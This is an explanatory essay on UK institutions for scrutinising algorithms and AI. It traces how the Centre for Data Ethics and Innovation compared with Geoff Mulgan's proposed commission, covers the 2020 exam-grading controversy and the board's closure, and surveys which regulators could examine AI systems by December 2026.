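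Ministers were more interested in growth. The AI review they did commission, by the computer scientist Wendy Hall and the technology executive Jérôme Pesenti, reported in October 2017 with 18 recommendations for making the UK the best place for AI businesses. In November the government responded to the review in its industrial strategy, where it also announced the Centre for Data Ethics and Innovation.

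In December 2017 the Institute for Public Policy Research (IPPR), a centre-left think tank, called for something stronger. Its report *Managing automation* proposed new public institutions to "inform and regulate" the use of automating technologies, including an authority for the ethical use of robotics and AI. Mulgan's plan also included informing the public, but regulating went beyond it. IPPR's main concern was who would gain from automation, and it also proposed new forms of collective ownership to spread the profits. As with the academies, the resemblance to Mulgan's proposal does not establish that IPPR drew on it.

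## How the Centre for Data Ethics and Innovation compared with the proposal

Ministers announced the Centre for Data Ethics and Innovation in November 2017 and promised it £9 million over three years, but it did not have a board until a year later. In June 2018 the Department for Digital, Culture, Media and Sport published its *Centre for Data Ethics and Innovation Consultation* (2018), which asked for views on how the Centre should work. Ministers wanted it to look for gaps in the rules on data and AI, promote good practice and advise government. It would not regulate anything, because they thought existing regulators should hold any new powers. They promised to give it a basis in law "as soon as possible", and accepted that it might later need a legal power to request information from businesses and public bodies.

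More than 100 organisations and individuals replied. Some businesses thought the plans paid too much attention to ethics and too little to innovation, while charities and academics doubted that a body with close links to industry could challenge it. Ministers kept both ethics and innovation as aims. Their response in November, the Department for Digital, Culture, Media and Sport's *Centre for Data Ethics and Innovation* (2018), set up the Centre as an advisory committee of the department, staffed by the department's civil servants. The chair was Roger Taylor, who had co-founded a health data company and also chaired Ofqual, the exams regulator for England. The minister Margot James told MPs in a debate that the Centre would in due course be "totally independent of the Government".

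The response required ministers to answer the Centre's main recommendations within six months, rather than once a year as the June plan had proposed. The final terms also dropped the draft's requirement that the Centre report regularly to Parliament on whether regulation was adequate. The Centre would send an annual report to the Secretary of State, who would pass it on to Parliament.

### Nesta's claim to the idea

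In July 2018 Nesta told journalists that its Machine Intelligence Commission was "now being implemented by the government" as the Centre. In an annex to the June consultation, the Department for Digital, Culture, Media and Sport had listed Mulgan's paper among 14 reports and initiatives that provided "an important foundation" for the Centre's design. But where officials cited earlier calls for a new data governance or ethics body, they named the two academies, the MPs' big data report and the Royal Statistical Society, not Nesta. Mulgan's paper was evidently one of many influences on the Centre.

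| Feature | Machine Intelligence Commission | Centre for Data Ethics and Innovation |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Remit | Algorithms, machine learning and big data in all sectors | Data and AI in all sectors |
| Independence from ministers | A new public institution; rules on appointments and funding not specified | Board recruited by open competition; staff, budget and office supplied by a ministry; work programme agreed with the Secretary of State |
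| Legal basis | Not specified | None; ministers promised an Act |
| Powers of investigation | "Strong", but legal force not specified | None to compel evidence |
| Powers of approval | None | None |
| Public engagement | An aim, with no stated method | Discussion groups and opinion polls |

The Centre and Mulgan's proposed commission had similar remits, and neither could approve products. They differed most on investigation, which Mulgan had made central to his proposal and ministers left for later.

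### What the Centre could do without powers

Taylor's February 2019 evidence to MPs appears in the House of Commons Science and Technology Committee's *Work of the Centre for Data Ethics and Innovation* (2019). Darren Jones, a Labour MP who had tried and failed to give the Centre a basis in law, asked what powers it would have if the Department for Work and Pensions refused to cooperate. Taylor said it had none, though it could say publicly that it had a concern and had been refused. He hoped the Centre would earn a good enough reputation for departments to welcome it. If it didn't, he said, a power to require information would be the natural first request.

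He supported putting the Centre into law and hoped ministers would address this early in 2020, but he did not think the delay would make "the blindest bit of difference", because the board would act independently anyway. He was right about the board's advice but less so about access to evidence, and acting independently had no bearing on whether a later minister could close the board.

Jones described a case in which academics had reviewed the ethics of a police force's predictive software. The suppliers said their algorithms were commercially sensitive, and the documents were so heavily redacted that the reviewers could conclude very little. Taylor agreed that the Centre would have to work with regulators that could demand unredacted papers, but at that point its arrangements with them were informal. He had a budget of £2.5 million for the year. He told the House of Commons Science and Technology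 Committee that the Centre could not audit the algorithms of banks or police forces, so it relied on their willingness to test methods with it.

The Centre's review of online targeting shows how this worked in practice. Online targeting means using data about people to choose which adverts, posts and videos each of them sees. The Centre commissioned a summary of the research, invited evidence, studied eight regulators and interviewed the platforms. It also ran discussion groups around the country, whose members learned how Facebook and YouTube select content before giving their opinions. Taylor told the House of Lords Select Committee on Democracy and Digital Technologies (2020) that people were worried to learn that a system might identify a teenager with anxiety. They did not want a ban, but a clear majority wanted regulation backed by law. The public engagement was good and went beyond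 what Mulgan had spelled out.

The Centre for Data Ethics and Innovation did much less inspection than Mulgan had proposed. Its *Online targeting* (2020) acknowledges that the major platforms held much of the evidence about their effects on people, which made proper scrutiny impossible. When a peer asked Taylor whether the companies were hiding something "very naughty", he answered that "we do not know", though he guessed that they were not. The Centre did find one useful way to test a platform from the outside, by chance. It had bought Twitter adverts aimed at people who were influential in the debate about targeting, and when recipients clicked to ask why they had received one, the only reason given was that they lived in the UK.

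The review recommended that the planned regulator for online harms have the power to demand information and to make platforms open their data to independent experts and researchers. The Centre had no such power itself. "We cannot rely on the good will of social media companies," Taylor told the House of Lords Select Committee on Democracy and Digital Technologies. The Online Safety Act 2023 gave strong information powers to Ofcom, the communications regulator, but it is hard to say how much the review contributed. Ministers had planned a regulator since 2019, though according to the UK government's *Update on online targeting*, evidence and analysis that the Centre shared with officials during the review informed the policies they were then developing.

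A second review by the Centre for Data Ethics and Innovation, *Review into bias in algorithmic decision-making* (2020), covered recruitment, finance, policing and local government. The Centre interviewed firms that build or use such tools, commissioned polls, and paid a defence think tank to study policing and a technology company to study ways of reducing bias. The review made 17 recommendations. The most important was to require every public body to publish how and why it uses any algorithm that significantly affects decisions about individuals. The Centre saw no need yet for a new regulator or a new Act on algorithmic bias. It wanted the Equality and Human Rights Commission, which enforces discrimination law, to build its capacity to investigate.

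Interviews and research of this sort can show what kinds of bias are likely and which laws apply, but not whether a particular employer's software rejects too many women. In the Institute for the Future of Work's *Reviewing bias is welcome* (2020), an adviser to the review wrote that the review "does not go far enough". She objected to its terms of reference because, in her view, the word "bias" suggests individual prejudice and draws attention away from the older inequalities that algorithms can amplify.

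### Calls for stronger scrutiny

In May 2018, before the Centre opened, the Commons Science and Technology Committee welcomed it in a report on algorithms, but wanted it to have a legal duty to report to Parliament every year. The MPs also called for a published list of the significant algorithms in central government. They wanted the Centre to start work immediately on which tools to use against bias, including audits, certification and ethics boards. They did not ask for the Centre to have investigative powers. Instead, they wanted the Information Commissioner to consider whether the Commissioner's office needed greater powers where sector regulators did not treat algorithms as a priority.

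In a November 2019 lecture on algorithms and the law, Lord Sales, a justice of the UK Supreme Court, went further and proposed an expert commission to review important code before it was used. Its programmers, lawyers and ethicists would see commercially sensitive code on condition that they kept it confidential, which would have dealt with the redactions that Jones described. Sales worried that judges usually see a case after the harm has occurred, and that neither they nor the people affected can easily read the code. A review before use is closer to Tutt's agency than to Mulgan's commission, but Sales and Mulgan both thought that the public needed experts with access to act on its behalf.

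### The 2020 exam grades

The following summer provided a test of these ideas. Ministers had cancelled school exams because of Covid-19, so Ofqual had to find another way to award grades. Schools in England gave each pupil a predicted grade and ranked the pupils in each subject. A statistical model then set the grades for most classes, mainly from the school's results in previous years and the pupils' earlier attainment. A very able pupil at a school with a poor record could therefore get a lower grade because of earlier pupils' results. Teachers' more generous predictions counted for more in very small classes, which are more common in private schools.

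The model lowered almost 40% of teachers' assessments by at least one grade, according to Research Live's *Statistics body calls for exam results review*. A-level results came out on 13 August. After four days of protest, the government dropped the model and let pupils have the grades their teachers had given them.

Taylor therefore chaired both the body that advised ministers on algorithmic bias and the regulator behind the most disputed algorithm in the country. Byline Times (2020) accused him of ignoring his own advice about biased data. This is only partly fair, because Ofqual had checked whether its grades disadvantaged particular groups of pupils and reported no sign that the process had introduced bias. A better criticism is that he had a conflict of interest. In 2019 MPs had asked Taylor whether he had time for both jobs, but not what would happen if the Centre needed to examine Ofqual.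 The Centre's bias review, published three months after the results, mentioned the episode but did not discuss it in depth.

Taylor apologised, and told MPs in a session published by UK Parliament that Ofqual accepted its share of responsibility. But *Written submission from Roger Taylor, Chair of Ofqual* defends the principle of adjusting grades, because some teachers mark far more generously than others. The Centre for Progressive Policy's *Ex head of Ofqual argues failure to learn lessons* (2021) gives his later view that the fault lay in poor policy making and the algorithm had not malfunctioned. He has a point, since the model did roughly what its designers wanted, keeping national results in line with earlier years. People objected to judging an individual by a school's record. A purely technical audit might have missed this, and Mulgan wanted social scientists and lawyers on the commission's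 staff for this kind of problem.

An inspector with access to the model in June or July could have warned ministers in time to change course. No outside body did this. The Royal Statistical Society had offered experts in the spring, but it would not accept the confidentiality terms Ofqual wanted. The society then asked for a formal review, which the Office for Statistics Regulation (OSR) took on. *OSR review of approach to developing statistical models* dates the result to March 2021, almost seven months after the grades came out, and notes that regulating operational decisions is outside OSR's role.

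Public attitudes changed less than the protests might suggest. The Centre for Data Ethics and Innovation polled people before the results and again in October. Among those who knew that organisations used algorithms to help make decisions about people, the share who objected in principle to even a "fair and accurate" algorithm rose from 19% to 23%. This is weak support for Mulgan's prediction that scandals would become a major barrier to progress, although few people would have much reason to oppose the algorithm described in the question.

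### How the Centre ended

Ministers never introduced the promised law. In The Record's *British government quietly sacks entire board of independent AI advisers*, a former senior official told Alexander Martin that staff had at first assumed the Centre would leave government. By the end, the Centre was on its fourth prime minister and seventh secretary of state, who the official said "weren't invested in what we were doing". In 2023 the Centre became fully part of the new Department for Science, Innovation and Technology.

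The advisory board met for the last time on 5 September 2023 and closed four days later. According to minutes released by the Centre for Data Ethics and Innovation (2023), members worried that the department's other AI priorities would crowd out the Centre's work, and that staff were being diverted from its algorithmic transparency project. A minister, John Whittingdale, thanked them and said the department would still like to draw on their expertise.

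The department said that members had fixed terms and that it now wanted advice from a wider group. Viscount Camrose, another minister, repeated this in a written answer in UK Parliament's *Centre for Data Ethics and Innovation* (2023). The interim chair, Neil Lawrence, told The Record that he had "strong suspicions" about the decision and that nobody had discussed it with him beforehand. Another member had expected the board to continue. This member pointed out that the board's members had gone through the public appointments process and kept minutes, whereas officials would choose whom to consult from a pool of experts.

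The eight members left when their fixed terms ended, so "sacks" is a strong word, but that does not explain why ministers appointed no successors. Ministers could close the board without an Act because no Act had created it. The same was true of the Royal Commission on Environmental Pollution.

The staff continued their work, and in February 2024 the department renamed the Centre the Responsible Technology Adoption Unit. The Centre's most lasting product is probably a standard form on which public bodies describe their algorithms. The form grew out of the bias review's recommendation for a transparency duty, and in 2024 the government made it compulsory for central departments through policy rather than law.

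### Who examines AI systems in December 2026

By the time the board closed, ministers had moved their attention and money to the most advanced AI models. The Frontier AI Taskforce, set up in 2023 with £100 million, became the AI Safety Institute that November and the AI Security Institute in February 2025. Its researchers test leading models, sometimes before release, for dangerous abilities such as helping with cyberattacks or biological weapons. This testing is much closer to the inspection Mulgan wanted than anything the Centre did. But the Institute is part of a ministry, concentrates on a few very capable models, and has access to them because their developers agree to provide it.

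Several regulators do have legal powers over AI in their own fields:

| Body | What it can examine | Main legal powers |
| --- | --- | --- |
| AI Security Institute | The most capable general models | None; access is by agreement |
| Data protection regulator | Systems that use personal data | Demand information, audit without consent, compel interviews, fine |
| Ofcom | Algorithms of social media and search services | Demand information, require tests and demonstrations, fine |
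| Financial Conduct Authority | Systems used by financial firms | Demand documents, order expert reports, restrict or fine firms |
| Medicines and Healthcare products Regulatory Agency | Software that counts as a medical device | Inspect, remove products from the market |
| Equality and Human Rights Commission | Suspected unlawful discrimination | Require documents and testimony in a formal investigation |

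These powers are greater than they were in 2016. For example, the Data (Use and Access) Act 2025 gave the data protection regulator the power to compel interviews. The regulator has also moved into areas with no specialist watchdog. In 2024 it reported on audits of companies that sell AI recruitment tools, and found that some of the tools guessed applicants' sex and ethnicity from their names. The companies took part voluntarily, but knew the regulator could have insisted. No body has a general right to inspect algorithms regardless of sector, so a system that uses no personal data and belongs to an unregulated business may still escape scrutiny.

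The Labour government elected in July 2024 promised binding rules for the developers of the most powerful models. That November Peter Kyle, then technology secretary, said a bill would give legal force to the companies' voluntary agreements on testing and turn the Institute into a body at arm's length from ministers. The UK still had no such law in December 2026, when Business Quarter reported that the prime minister, Andy Burnham, wanted international principles to come first. Lord Holmes, a Conservative peer, has twice introduced a bill to create an AI Authority that would look for gaps between regulators, but it has not become law.

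### Mulgan's later work on institutions

Mulgan left Nesta at the end of 2019 for University College London, and later co-founded The Institutional Architecture Lab, which works on designing new public bodies. In 2023 he and several co-authors, including Thomas Malone of the Massachusetts Institute of Technology, proposed a Global AI Observatory. They modelled it on the Intergovernmental Panel on Climate Change, which assesses the science for governments but leaves policy to them. The observatory would keep a database of incidents and a register of important AI systems, and publish an annual report on where the technology was heading.

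Like the 2016 proposal, the plan has one body find out what is happening and leaves others to make the rules. It also has the same weakness, because a register is only as good as the information developers supply. An international observatory would have even less chance than a national commission of compelling developers to report, unless governments passed laws requiring them to.
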